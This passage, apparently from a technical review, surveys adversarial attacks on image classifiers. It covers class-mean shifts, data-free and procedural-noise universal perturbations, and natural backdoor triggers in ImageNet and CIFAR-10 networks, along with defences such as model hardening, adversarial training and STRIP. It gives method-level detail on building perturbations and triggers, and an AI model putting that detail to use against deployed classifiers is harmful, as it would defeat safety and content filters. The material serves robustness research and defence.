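Dividing by ‖δ‖ makes the perturbation's ℓ2 length exactly ε, and the factor −y moves each input towards the other class. In the example above, δ is 0.1 in every feature and has length 3, so the shift of 0.2 per feature corresponds to ε = 6. The attacker needs the two averages and the input's correct label.

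This works on a linear classifier because the average score of a class equals the score of its average input. At ε = 2‖δ‖, the shift moves the average of one class onto the average of the other, so the shifted class gets the other class's average score, whatever the classifier's weights. If the classifier was accurate before the shift, that score is normally on the wrong side of zero for the shifted class.

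The idea goes back to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which proved that the distance between class means limits the robustness of every accurate linear classifier. Its example uses small square images with a vertical line in one class and a horizontal line in the other. Every pixel is slightly brighter in the first class. The lines appear in every position, so they average out, and the class means differ only in overall brightness.

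A linear classifier can separate these images perfectly by adding up the pixels. Suppose the images are 5 × 5, with 0.02 added to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtracted from every pixel in the other class. Darkening each pixel of a vertical-line image by just over 0.02 then flips the label, though the line is still vertical. No perfectly accurate linear classifier is harder to fool, because linear classifiers cannot separate the classes without the brightness difference. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line. On 2 × 2 images, Fawzi and colleagues show that fooling a quadratic classifier requires a plainly visible change to the line.

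Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are not flexible enough for their task. In their images, the line's direction identifies the class perfectly even after an attacker changes the brightness, so a more flexible classifier can resist the attack. More flexibility would not help on Tsipras and colleagues' data, because the strong feature there is right only 95% of the time. A perturbation computed from class means can therefore work against every accurate model on one dataset but fail against the better models on another.

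### A condition for non-linear models

Tramèr and colleagues treat a network as a linear classifier applied to computed features, f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ is every layer except the last and w is the last layer's weights. The attacker shifts the pixels, but w acts on the features, and a non-linear φ may cause the features to shift in some other direction.

Let D be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and D. We can split the effect of the perturbation on the features into a part along D and a part at right angles to it:

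φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α·D + β·D⊥

where D⊥ has the same length as D. According to the theorem, the perturbation fools the classifier with non-zero probability if Δ is large compared with the classifier's error rate and

average of (−y·α) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |β|

The left side measures how far the shift moves the features towards the other class, in units of half the distance between the class averages. A value of 1 is enough to bring the average score to zero. The second term on the right is a safety margin, in case the sideways movement raises the score of the correct class.

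That margin is too small as published. The proof assumes that the cosine between w and the sideways direction is at most 1 − Δ, but by Pythagoras's theorem it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). The multiplier should therefore be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. If Δ = 0.6 and the sideways movement averages 0.3, the published condition requires 1.2 and the corrected one requires 1.4. For a linear model, φ changes nothing and β is zero, so both conditions reduce to ε ≥ ‖δ‖.

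Even with the correction, the theorem guarantees only that the average score for the correct class falls to zero or below, so at least some inputs must reach the wrong side of the decision boundary. But if 99 inputs have a score of 0.1 and one has a score of −10, the average is negative and the classifier is still 99% accurate. An experiment is needed to find how many inputs the shift causes the classifier to get wrong.

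### Accuracy on shifted digits and malware

Tramèr and colleagues tested the shift on handwritten 3s and 7s with ε = 4. Some of the shifted digits show a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily. The cosine in the table is Δ, and the last column shows whether, according to the paper, φ preserves the shift well enough for the published theorem.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Cosine | Meets the condition |
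|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Random guessing between two classes is 50% accurate, so the shift leaves the first three models near or below chance. The convolutional network has the largest cosine but loses the least accuracy. Its last layer is well aligned with the difference between the classes' average features, but its earlier layers do not convert the pixel shift into a shift in that direction. The network still misclassifies 24% of the shifted digits, compared with 0.1% of clean ones, so a model that fails the condition can still be vulnerable.

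The correction matters most for the middle two rows. It raises the multiplier from 0.96 to 1.69 for the quadratic model and from 0.47 to 1.08 for the fully connected network, and either model might fail the stricter test. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the theorem that every accurate quadratic classifier of these digits is vulnerable to the shift. That conclusion is less certain than the accuracy figures, which don't depend on the theorem.

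Using only the class means makes an attack somewhat weaker. With a cosine of 0.55, a direct attack of length 2.2 would lower the linear model's score as much as a class-mean shift of length 4. The difference seems modest against the quadratic model, where the class-mean shift caused 49% error and gradient examples of the same length transferred just over 60% of the time, though the two figures don't count exactly the same inputs.

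Tramèr and colleagues also tried all ten digits. For an input of class i, they chose another class j and moved each pixel by 0.3 in the direction of the sign of the difference between the two classes' averages. Accuracy fell to between 2% (for a linear model) and 66% (for a convolutional network). Unlike in the test with only 3s and 7s, a wrong answer here could be a class other than j, so these figures don't measure how often a model predicted j.

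The malware test is a useful check because an average app is less meaningful than an average digit and need not correspond to any possible program. The classifiers had over 94% accuracy on clean apps, each described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Shifting an app along the difference in means and rounding the result changed fewer than ten features on average, but lowered accuracy to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. In a separate experiment, flipping ten features at random did not raise the error rate. So the accuracy loss depended on the direction of the change here too, although the neural network lost less accuracy than the fully connected one did on digits.

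### What the averages miss

A class mean records the average of each feature but not how features vary together. Suppose the noise in two neighbouring pixels has a correlation of 0.9, and only the first pixel's average differs between the classes. The difference in means points entirely along the first pixel. But the best linear classifier weights the two pixels in the ratio 1 to −0.9, because subtracting the second removes much of the noise in the first. The cosine between the classifier's weights and the difference in means is 0.74. Pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which probably helps explain why the linear digit model's cosine was only 0.55.

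The class-mean shift can completely miss the XOR pattern that Tramèr and colleagues added to their digits, because only the product of the two central pixels indicates the class. If each pixel takes opposite values equally often within each class, its average is zero in both classes, and the shift does not change it. An attacker could find this weakness in the data by averaging the product of the two pixels. Fawzi and colleagues' bound for quadratic classifiers uses this kind of average for each pair of pixels.

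An image with 150,000 values has more than 11 billion pairs of values, so an attacker cannot try every statistic and has to guess which ones affect the victim model. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) shows theoretically that, for certain two-layer ReLU networks, adversarial directions for the network also work on linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold. A direction that would fool any sensible linear classifier of the data may therefore fail on a network trained on the same data.

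### Statistical adversaries in ImageNet

Mandal and colleagues ask whether dataset statistics can also provide directions that push ordinary photograph classifiers towards a chosen class, without optimising an attack on any victim or surrogate model. They contrast this with attacks that need a model. Attackers usually compute universal perturbations from a network. Frequency-domain attacks build perturbations from regular wave patterns and use the victim's responses to choose among them. Attacks based on Fisher geometry measure how sensitive a trained network's output probabilities are to each change in the input.

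They first search ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, then use statistical controls to remove links that arose by chance. Finally, they test whether the remaining signals change models' predictions in the expected way. They conclude that the signals do so "directly and predictably", that the effects transfer across model architectures, and that they are "more targeted than generic corruptions".

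The second stage is necessary because a search over many patterns and labels will always turn up some coincidences. If a measurement unrelated to the labels is averaged over 1,300 images per class, about the number in ImageNet, each class average will typically be off by 0.028 standard deviations. With 1,000 classes, the highest average will be about 0.09 standard deviations above the true value, and testing hundreds of measurements will produce larger flukes. One standard remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, repeat the search each time, and keep only links stronger than those found in the shuffled data.

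Controlling for chance does not remove every link that a person would call spurious. If photographs of one kind of fish usually show an angler's hands, the link between hands and that label is real and will appear again in new images from the same source. A study of statistical adversaries needs to keep such links, because a model may have learned them too. The third stage is also needed because, even when a link is strong and real, a model may have learned something else that separates the same classes.

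Mandal and colleagues compare their signals to backdoor triggers, though nobody planted the signals. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier example of such a natural backdoor in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, noting that a small change to an image can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data label it "tennis ball." Mandal and colleagues recommend that dataset auditors treat spurious patterns as a possible means of attack as well as a source of bias.

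Tramèr and colleagues had already computed an adversarial direction from data alone in 2017 and tested it on several kinds of model. In 2026, Mandal and colleagues mainly add the ImageNet setting and the claim about targets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of varied photographs, and its classifiers are much larger than the digit models. The class-mean result also gives little reason to expect success on ImageNet, because the shift was least effective on the convolutional network, the model most like an ImageNet classifier.

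The comparison with a trigger also implies something stronger than a class-mean shift. Tramèr and colleagues' version for many classes uses a different perturbation for each pair of true and target classes, which would mean 999,000 for ImageNet. A trigger works on images of many classes, so an attacker would need only one per target and would not have to know what the image shows. Showing that one signal per target works this way on large networks would be an advance on the 2017 result.

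### Becoming the top label or only rising in rank

Mandal and colleagues' abstract reports its findings without figures, so a signal that "alters predictions" could have a very large or a very small effect. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a sheepdog a 90% probability of "sheepdog" and a 0.01% probability of "tennis ball". A signal might raise the probability of "tennis ball" 200-fold, to 2%, which could move it from a rank in the hundreds to second. But the network would still classify the photograph as "sheepdog", so by the usual definition the attack would have failed.

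Three different results could therefore all count as moving predictions towards a target:

- The target's score or rank improves.
- The target enters the top five, or some other top group.
- The target becomes the top label.

Only the last is a successful targeted attack on a classifier that outputs one label. The others can still matter in practice, because a search engine may use the top five labels and a filter may raise an alarm whenever one class's probability passes a low threshold. They are also evidence that the model responds to the pattern, which is enough to support a claim about what the model learned from the data, but they are much weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit the pattern.

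Each measure needs to leave out images on which the target did well from the start. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), which generates adversarial images instead of adding a perturbation, does this for the top five. Its conditional success rate is

(images where the target moves from outside the top five to inside) / (images where it started outside)

In one of its settings, only 320 of 600 images qualified, because the target was already in the top five for the other 280. Without the filter, an attack that did nothing would have scored 47%. The same problem could affect statistical adversaries if the test images include classes that resemble the target or often appear with it.

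Perturbation size matters just as much. A faint copy of a tennis ball laid over the sheepdog would also raise "tennis ball" in the ranking, but if the copy were strong enough, a person would see the ball and the image would no longer be an adversarial example. A claim about rank or top labels therefore needs a stated norm and budget, or at least evidence that people still see the original object.

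### Why generic corruptions are an easy comparison

Generic corruptions, such as blur, noise and loss of contrast, degrade an image but are not designed to favour any class. A signal chosen for its link to a label should be more targeted than these corruptions, so this comparison is an easy test to pass. It can also be misleading, because generic corruptions sometimes shift predictions towards a few classes.

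*Almost for Free* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The paper computes a small image filter that makes an ImageNet ResNet misclassify as many images as possible, without targeting a particular class. If the wrong labels were spread evenly, each of the 1,000 classes would receive 0.1% of them. With the weaker of two filter strengths, the network labeled 39.1% of the successfully attacked images "window screen". With the stronger one, it labeled 20.1% "swing" and 10.4% "mountain bike", and rarely used "window screen".

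Someone who had picked "window screen" as the target in advance could have presented the weaker filter as a highly targeted attack. The filter may push models towards that class because of how it changes the image's texture, since its design used no statistics about window screens. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw predictions concentrate in a similar way under universal perturbations. A signal derived from one class's images therefore counts as targeted only if it pushes models towards that class more than other changes of the same size and similar texture do.

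*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026), a study of attacks on image encoders, uses a measure that would help. For each class, the paper computes a margin, which is the class's logit minus a kind of average over the logits of all other classes. It then subtracts the average change in margin for 16 randomly chosen other classes from the change for the target:

target-specific effect = change for the target − average change for the 16 others

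Suppose a signal linked to "tennis ball" raises that class's margin by 1.2. If it raises the margins of the other 16 random classes by 1.1 on average, only 0.1 of the effect is specific to tennis balls. If it raises them by 0.2, the specific effect is 1.0. The random classes may not include a class the model favours, such as "window screen", so it would also help to add the "window screen" signal to the same images instead and check that the "tennis ball" margin does not rise as much.

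The same study calibrates its measure of an attack's effect by blending images with a real picture of the target class, which makes up 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the blend. It requires an attack to match the 50% blend, a threshold it set before testing the attacks. The blends also make a null result informative, because they show whether the judging network could have detected the target at all. The same controls would let a researcher report that a statistical adversary has, for instance, the same effect as a 10% blend, which is easier to interpret than "more targeted than noise".

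### How a model can come back in

A perturbation computed from dataset statistics can still depend on a model if somebody tests many candidates on that model and keeps those that work. Suppose a researcher derives 200 signals with no systematic effect, so each changes the target's score on a network by a random amount. The best of the 200 will average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. Reporting that signal's success on the same network would present a chance result as a property of the data.

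This kind of selection is also a simple form of attack. The researcher uses the network's outputs to choose among perturbations, as an attacker with query access would, though without computing gradients. Testing the chosen signals on new images shows that they didn't work on the first set just by chance, but the choice still depended on the network. Testing them on other networks is an ordinary transfer experiment, with the first network as a crude surrogate. Success depends on the data alone only if the researcher fixes the signals and their strength before querying any network, and then reports all of the results.

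Work on natural backdoors has often used models to construct the patterns. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) constructed its patterns using 100 images and three ImageNet networks, then found that they also worked on other architectures. Mandal and colleagues ask whether such patterns can be constructed without the networks. To answer this, they must use the tests in their third stage only to measure the signals, not to select them.

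Even the class-mean shift is not entirely independent of models. A nearest-mean classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. For two classes, its score is linear and its weights point along the difference between the means, so an ℓ2 gradient attack on it produces exactly the class-mean perturbation. In the example with 900 features, this perturbation is also the FGSM attack on the best linear rule.

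The class-mean shift can be accurately described as a transfer attack with a very weak surrogate, the nearest-mean classifier. Unlike a trained network, this classifier has no random starting parameters, training schedule or hidden layers, and anyone who computes it from the same data gets the same result. If its perturbation fools a deep network, the shared weakness must come from the data or from how both models respond to differences between class averages, not from a shared quirk of training.

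## Deciding whether a vulnerability belongs to the model or to the data

Knowing what someone computed a perturbation from, and which models it fools, still leaves open why those models are vulnerable. These are separate facts about a perturbation, and every combination of them occurs:

| | Fools many models | Fools few or no others |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from a model | The universal perturbation from VGG-19, which also fooled VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on most images | Nakkiran's examples, which fooled their source network and hardly any new ones |
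| Not computed from a model | The class-mean shift, which left three of four digit classifiers near or below chance | Reversing the XOR pattern in the altered digits, which fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one |

A weakness can come from the data and still not transfer, as in the XOR example. That weakness certainly comes from the data, since Tramèr and colleagues added the pattern themselves, but the linear model could not learn it.

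The difference between the columns is a matter of degree, and where a vulnerability falls depends on which victim models a researcher tests. The class-mean shift caused only 24% error on a convolutional network, so a researcher who had tested only that network might have put the shift in the right-hand column.

### A universal perturbation computed without images

In a "data-free" attack, the attacker uses a network but no photographs. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, begin with a random pattern and add it to an image of random noise. They cut ten regions out of the result, enlarge each one to full size, then rotate, rescale or shuffle it. They adjust the pattern so that adding it to these pieces makes the network's convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. When the attacker adds the pattern to a real photograph,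 the exaggerated responses interfere with the features the network would normally extract.

The table compares a pattern computed this way from ResNet-152 with one from SGA-UAP, an attack that uses ImageNet photographs. The data-free attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. Each figure is the share of images whose label changed.

| Victim | Computed without photographs | Computed with photographs |
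|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 itself | 85.7% | 94.0% |
| VGG-16 | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| VGG-19 | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.0% | 64.1% |
| AlexNet | 58.8% | 51.6% |

The photographs helped against the source network, but the pattern computed without them transferred better. Data could still be useful to an attacker, because the rotating and shuffling may explain the difference, and the attack that used photographs did better on average when GoogLeNet was the source.

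In the four-cell table, this perturbation clearly belongs at the top left, but its cause is harder to determine. The attacker had no images, but ResNet-152 learned its parameters from ImageNet, so information about ImageNet reached the perturbation through the network. Lee and colleagues saw traces of this information in one partly computed pattern, which a network classified as "safe", with cropped regions classified as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They also chose the attack's settings using ImageNet training images. Every victim model in the table had learned from ImageNet too, so the dataset could be responsible for the shared weakness.

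### Noise made from neither a model nor a dataset

Film and game studios use procedural noise, which a short formula generates, to draw textures such as clouds and marble. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried it as a universal perturbation. One kind, Perlin noise, blends random values placed on a grid into a smooth, cloudy surface S(x, y). They turned the surface into bands with

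sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

where a larger φ gives more bands. The other kind, Gabor noise, scatters many copies of a small striped spot over the image. Each formula has only four adjustable parameters.

They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the errors that one Perlin pattern caused on five networks, next to each network's error on clean photographs. The last network had the same design as the one above it but was also trained on adversarial examples computed from other networks.

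| Network | Error on clean images | Error with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

This pattern caused the highest error of the 1,000 on Inception v3, so choosing it required querying a network. A typical pattern needs no such choice and still works. The median Perlin pattern caused 57.7% error on Inception v3, while independent random changes of 16 to every pixel value caused 27.0%. Networks also influenced the choice of noise, because Co and colleagues picked kinds that resemble universal perturbations others had computed from networks.

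Procedural noise belongs at the bottom left of the four-cell table, next to the class-mean shift, but the class-mean shift uses statistics of the training data, while the noise uses no data. The fact that a perturbation did not come from a model is therefore no evidence that it came from a dataset.

The two also differ in how well they push images into a particular class. About 80% of the Perlin patterns pushed no more than 10% of images into any one class. There were exceptions, such as a Gabor pattern that made Inception v3 misclassify 61.8% of images and label 37.8% of those "window screen".

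### What transfer across architectures rules out

Mandal and colleagues take the transfer of their statistical adversaries across architectures as a sign that some vulnerabilities come from the dataset's structure rather than one model's idiosyncrasies. Transfer is good evidence against a quirk of one model. It is weaker evidence for the dataset, because networks with different architectures usually have other things in common:

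- Their layers may be of the same type. VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks differ in many ways, but all of them are convolutional.
- Their developers usually train them by similar methods, with backpropagation and correct labels. Adversarial examples rarely transferred between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, even on the same images.
- They may have started from the same pretrained network. Among the deepfake detectors, shared pretraining raised transfer by 9 to 21 percentage points.
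- They may prepare images in the same way, for instance by shrinking every photograph to 224 × 224 pixels.

Comparing networks can rule out only causes that differ between them. If a pattern fools both ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the weakness doesn't require ResNet-50's shortcut connections between layers, because VGG-19 has none. But both networks use convolution and were trained on ImageNet with backpropagation, so any of these could still be a cause.

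Co and colleagues accordingly attribute the transfer of procedural noise to all three. They also note that convolutional networks trained on natural images develop filters that look like the striped spots in Gabor noise. A network might need both convolutional layers and natural images to develop such filters, in which case it would make little sense to ask which one caused the weakness.

### Holding the data fixed and varying the model

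The most extensive tests of what causes a vulnerability have been done on natural backdoors. Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 ordinary pretrained models for triggers and found 315 (*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, 2024, the published version of *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*). One patch, covering 0.9% of the image, made a standard VGG-16 give the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

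Not all of the 315 are adversarial examples in the usual sense. Tao and colleagues require that a trigger not change how a person would classify the image, but they check only that it is no larger than the triggers in published backdoor attacks. One of those attacks replaces half the picture with part of an image from another class. The equivalent natural trigger worked 99.95% of the time on average, but a person might also be unsure how to classify some of those pictures.

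To test whether the vulnerability came from the model or the data, the researchers used eight networks trained on CIFAR-10. They built four triggers from 100 images to work on VGG-13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet together, then tried them on the other five networks. Two triggers changed a limited number of pixels, and two changed the look of the whole image. In each pair, one trigger was meant to make the networks classify every image as class 3, and the other was meant to do this only to images from class 5.

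Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time on the five new networks. The weakest, which changed the whole image and had to work on every class, succeeded about half the time on ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception v3, compared with 10% for random guessing. The two class-specific triggers had an easier task than the 10% baseline suggests, because classes 5 and 3 in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering are dogs and cats, which networks tend to confuse.

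Further tests show how far the model matters:

- Triggers built on two networks of one family generally worked better within that family than outside it. The class-specific trigger that changed few pixels was an exception and worked across families.
- Triggers built on ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer. In the other direction, a trigger for turning dogs into cats succeeded 80.4% of the time on the transformer it came from and 72.4% on ResNet-50.
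- Retraining a ResNet-18 with a smaller batch size, which is the number of images the network processes before each update, lowered success by around 20%. Across all the training settings they tried, most triggers kept a success rate of about 50% or more.

The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. This fits Nakkiran's distinction between features and bugs. It also means that, even with the same dataset and pair of architectures, whether a trigger transfers can depend on which network the attacker starts from.

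### Holding the model fixed and varying the data

Tao and colleagues conclude that dataset composition is the main cause of natural backdoors. But all eight networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so that experiment did not test other data. In one test they did vary the data, training three networks on different random selections of 80% of the training images. Triggers built on one network worked on the others between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time.

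The variation in this test was small. Two random selections of 80% share about 80% of their images, and the rest come from the same collection, photographed and labelled in similar ways. The networks were also similar in every other respect. One would therefore expect high transfer whether the weakness came from the data, the architecture or the training method.

A stronger test would keep the architecture and training the same but use a second dataset with the same classes and a different origin. If the triggers stopped working, the likely cause would be patterns particular to the first dataset. If they kept working, the cause would have to be the model or something both datasets share, such as the general statistics of photographs. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the frequencies in every training image, the nearby decision boundaries largely moved with them. This is direct evidence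 that data can determine where a network is weak, although it concerns whole bands of frequencies rather than individual triggers.

### Adding or removing the pattern

The most direct experiment changes one pattern in the training data, retrains the network and measures the effect. The relabelling experiment used a version of this for non-robust features in general. Khaddaj and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a way to measure a single feature. They define a feature as a rule that answers yes or no for each image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be a network's average output on images with that feature when exactly k of its training images have it and the image being tested is not among them. The feature's strength at k is then

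s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of one more training example. Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed should improve accuracy on that breed quickly, so its features are strong. One more image with grass in it should change very little.

To estimate these quantities, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them all as one class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the images. Each half contains 250 of the 500 altered images on average, but the number usually varies between about 230 and 270. Comparing networks trained on more altered images with those trained on fewer gives the effect of the square on the output.

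The same method could measure a natural pattern, because random halves of a dataset also differ in how many images contain it. Someone must first recognise the pattern in each image, which is easy for a red square that the researchers added and harder for a faint texture. The method also costs far more than most dataset owners could spend on each suspicious pattern.

A cheaper version removes all the images with the pattern and retrains a few networks. It needs a control, because taking away any large group of cat photographs will change how a network recognises cats. Suppose a pattern makes networks label other animals as cats, and the experiment gives these invented results:

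| Training images | Success on a convolutional network | Success on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 12% |
| Without the cat images that have the pattern | 15% | 10% |
| Without the same number of other cat images | 57% | 12% |

For the convolutional network, the images with the pattern account for about 42 percentage points of the trigger's success, the difference between the second and third rows. For the transformer, they account for about 2 points. The weakness therefore requires both the pattern in the data and a network that readily learns it. A researcher could wrongly blame the data alone after testing only the convolutional network, or the architecture alone after comparing the networks only on the first row. The 900-feature example of Tsipras and colleagues is similar, since a classifier needs the weak features only to exceed 95% accuracy.

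### Planted triggers and natural features

An experiment of this kind can show that a pattern in the data causes a weakness without showing how the pattern got there. Suppose a training set contains many photographs of cats in hats, and a classifier trained on it labels anything with a hat as a cat. The owners may have dressed up their cats, or an attacker may have edited the photographs. If both histories lead to the same images and labels, no test of the dataset alone can distinguish them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoor attacks in general without assumptions about natural data or about the attack.

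In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat images in ImageNet without changing any labels. Adding a hat to images of other classes then shifted the trained classifier's predictions towards cats. A natural counterpart is the "tennis ball" class, which an attacker can trigger in an ordinary ImageNet classifier by adding a small tennis ball to a photograph. On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other images makes networks more likely to predict "deer".

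The tennis ball is a less clear failure than the hat. A photograph with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball, and the classifier has to choose one label for a picture of two things, so the error may lie partly in the single-label task. But a hat is not part of a cat, and a classifier that infers one from the other has learned something false about the world, even if it is true of the training set.

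Some existing defences rely on the assumption that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network. Others rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned images not improving accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can often design a trigger that violates it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, reasoning that otherwise some natural feature would serve the attacker better. Their method flags and removes the images that contain the strongest feature. It could therefore flag a natural feature in a dataset that nobody has attacked.

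The term "natural backdoor" has a second use that is easy to mistake for this one. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) looks for objects that often appear together in existing photographs, so that researchers can study physical triggers without taking thousands of pictures. It represents each class as a point on a graph and links two classes if their objects appear in the same images. A well-connected object, such as jeans in the Open Images collection, is a candidate trigger.

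To create an attack, the researchers still have to relabel the images in which the trigger appears. In their example, they would change the label of every picture of a table with a pencil on it from "table" to "chair". Only a network trained on the changed labels treats a pencil as a trigger for "chair". The photographs are natural, but the backdoor comes from the relabelling. The networks that Tao and colleagues examined, by contrast, had learned from the original labels. Finding that two objects often appear together in ImageNet therefore doesn't show that ordinary ImageNet classifiers have a backdoor.

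### Proofs that blame the distribution itself

A much stronger claim about data is that some distributions leave every classifier vulnerable, whatever its architecture or training. The proofs use concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, if a region fills less than half the cube, nearly all of its volume lies close to its boundary. So if images of a class are spread evenly enough over the cube, most of them are close to points that the classifier labels differently.

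Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one such result, by Shafahi and colleagues. It applies to any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. A random image from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

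1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1.

For an evenly spread class, U = 1, and a budget of ε = 1 gives a probability of at least 99.3%. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so this budget allows a root-mean-square change of only 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. But almost every image in a class spread evenly over the cube would look like television static. Real photographs of one kind of thing occupy a tiny part of the cube, and the smaller that part is, the larger U must be.

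To estimate how much space each class occupies, the researchers fitted a box around each class in three image collections, aligning the box with the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of values in each image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels, 1.82 at 64 × 64 and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The classes therefore become more localised as resolution rises, and we can conclude less about them from the proof.

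With λ = 1.82, the guaranteed probability rises above zero only when the mean squared change exceeds about λ/π, or 0.58. That is a root-mean-square change of 0.76 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), enough to ruin any photograph. The attacks in the same study typically needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. For changes that small, the formula gives a negative lower bound on the probability, which is uninformative.

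Reliance on altered images weakens the estimates of λ. Fitting the box requires more images than there are pixel values, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The seed collection has only 300 originals per class. More varied photographs would probably fill a larger box and lower λ, but λ would need to be more than 5,000 times smaller for the bound to apply to a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴.

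None of this proves that a robust classifier of real images exists. Such a classifier also requires the classes to be well separated from one another, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images. They instead attacked networks at four resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. The root-mean-square change needed to fool an EfficientNet that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, on 90% of the seed photographs, fell from 1.4 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.66 at 400 × 400, on the 0–255 scale.

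"Easier" here means with a smaller change per pixel. The larger image has 39 times as many values, and the ℓ2 length of the same perturbations rose from about 0.6 to 1.8. Many tiny changes adding up, as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, could produce this result without any special property of the data. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

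### Changing the model, the training or the dataset

If a weakness is specific to one trained network, retraining from a different random start will defeat examples that an attacker has already computed. The new network will probably have weaknesses of its own, so retraining does little to stop an attacker who can inspect or query it. Changing the architecture has the same limit. The vision transformer resisted most triggers computed on ResNet-50 but was still vulnerable to those computed on the transformer itself.

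A weakness that comes from the data can sometimes be fixed without repairing the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports experiments with model hardening, which retrains a network on images carrying newly computed triggers. The table shows how often new triggers succeeded on a CIFAR-10 network after hardening.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Small patch | Change of style | Half of another image |
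|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 95.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Hardened with patches | 91.0% | 26.9% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Hardened with changes to the whole image | 92.0% | 82.1% | 35.8% | 100% |

Hardening lowers accuracy by one or two points. It works well against the kind of trigger used in the retraining but much less well against other kinds, so a developer has to anticipate which kinds an attacker will try.

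Ordinary adversarial training, which uses small perturbations computed separately for each image, is less suited to this problem. Tao and colleagues tested ImageNet networks trained with increasing ℓ2 perturbation budgets. Patch triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time at the smaller budgets. At a budget of 5, a patch had to be larger than the study allowed to work, but accuracy on clean images had fallen from 75.8% to 56.1%. Triggers that changed the whole image succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 1 and 60% at a budget of 3, so training with a larger budget did not reliably give more protection.

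Detecting triggers as they arrive is also harder when they are natural. STRIP, a defence against planted backdoors, blends each incoming image with many clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, because a planted patch tends to dominate whatever surrounds it. When tested on natural patches meant to work on every class, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of triggers on only four of 20 ImageNet networks. Natural triggers use features that the network also detects in clean images, so blending weakens them along with the rest of the image.

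If experiments trace a weakness to a pattern in the dataset, the dataset is worth auditing, as Mandal and colleagues recommend. For the cats in hats, the owner could add photographs of other animals in hats, so that a hat no longer predicts the label, or remove some of the photographs of cats wearing them. Neither remedy suits antlers, because they do help identify deer, and removing them from the data would take away useful information. A better repair might be to collect images that force the network to use the rest of the animal as well.

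An audit also has to cover the right data. Developers often take a network pretrained on ImageNet, freeze its early layers and train only the later ones on their own images. Co and colleagues warn that weaknesses in those early layers will carry over to the new model. The developer could audit every image in the new dataset and find nothing, because the pattern responsible is in ImageNet. The audit would also miss a backdoor that an attacker planted by editing a network's parameters directly, a method Tao and colleagues mention alongside poisoning.
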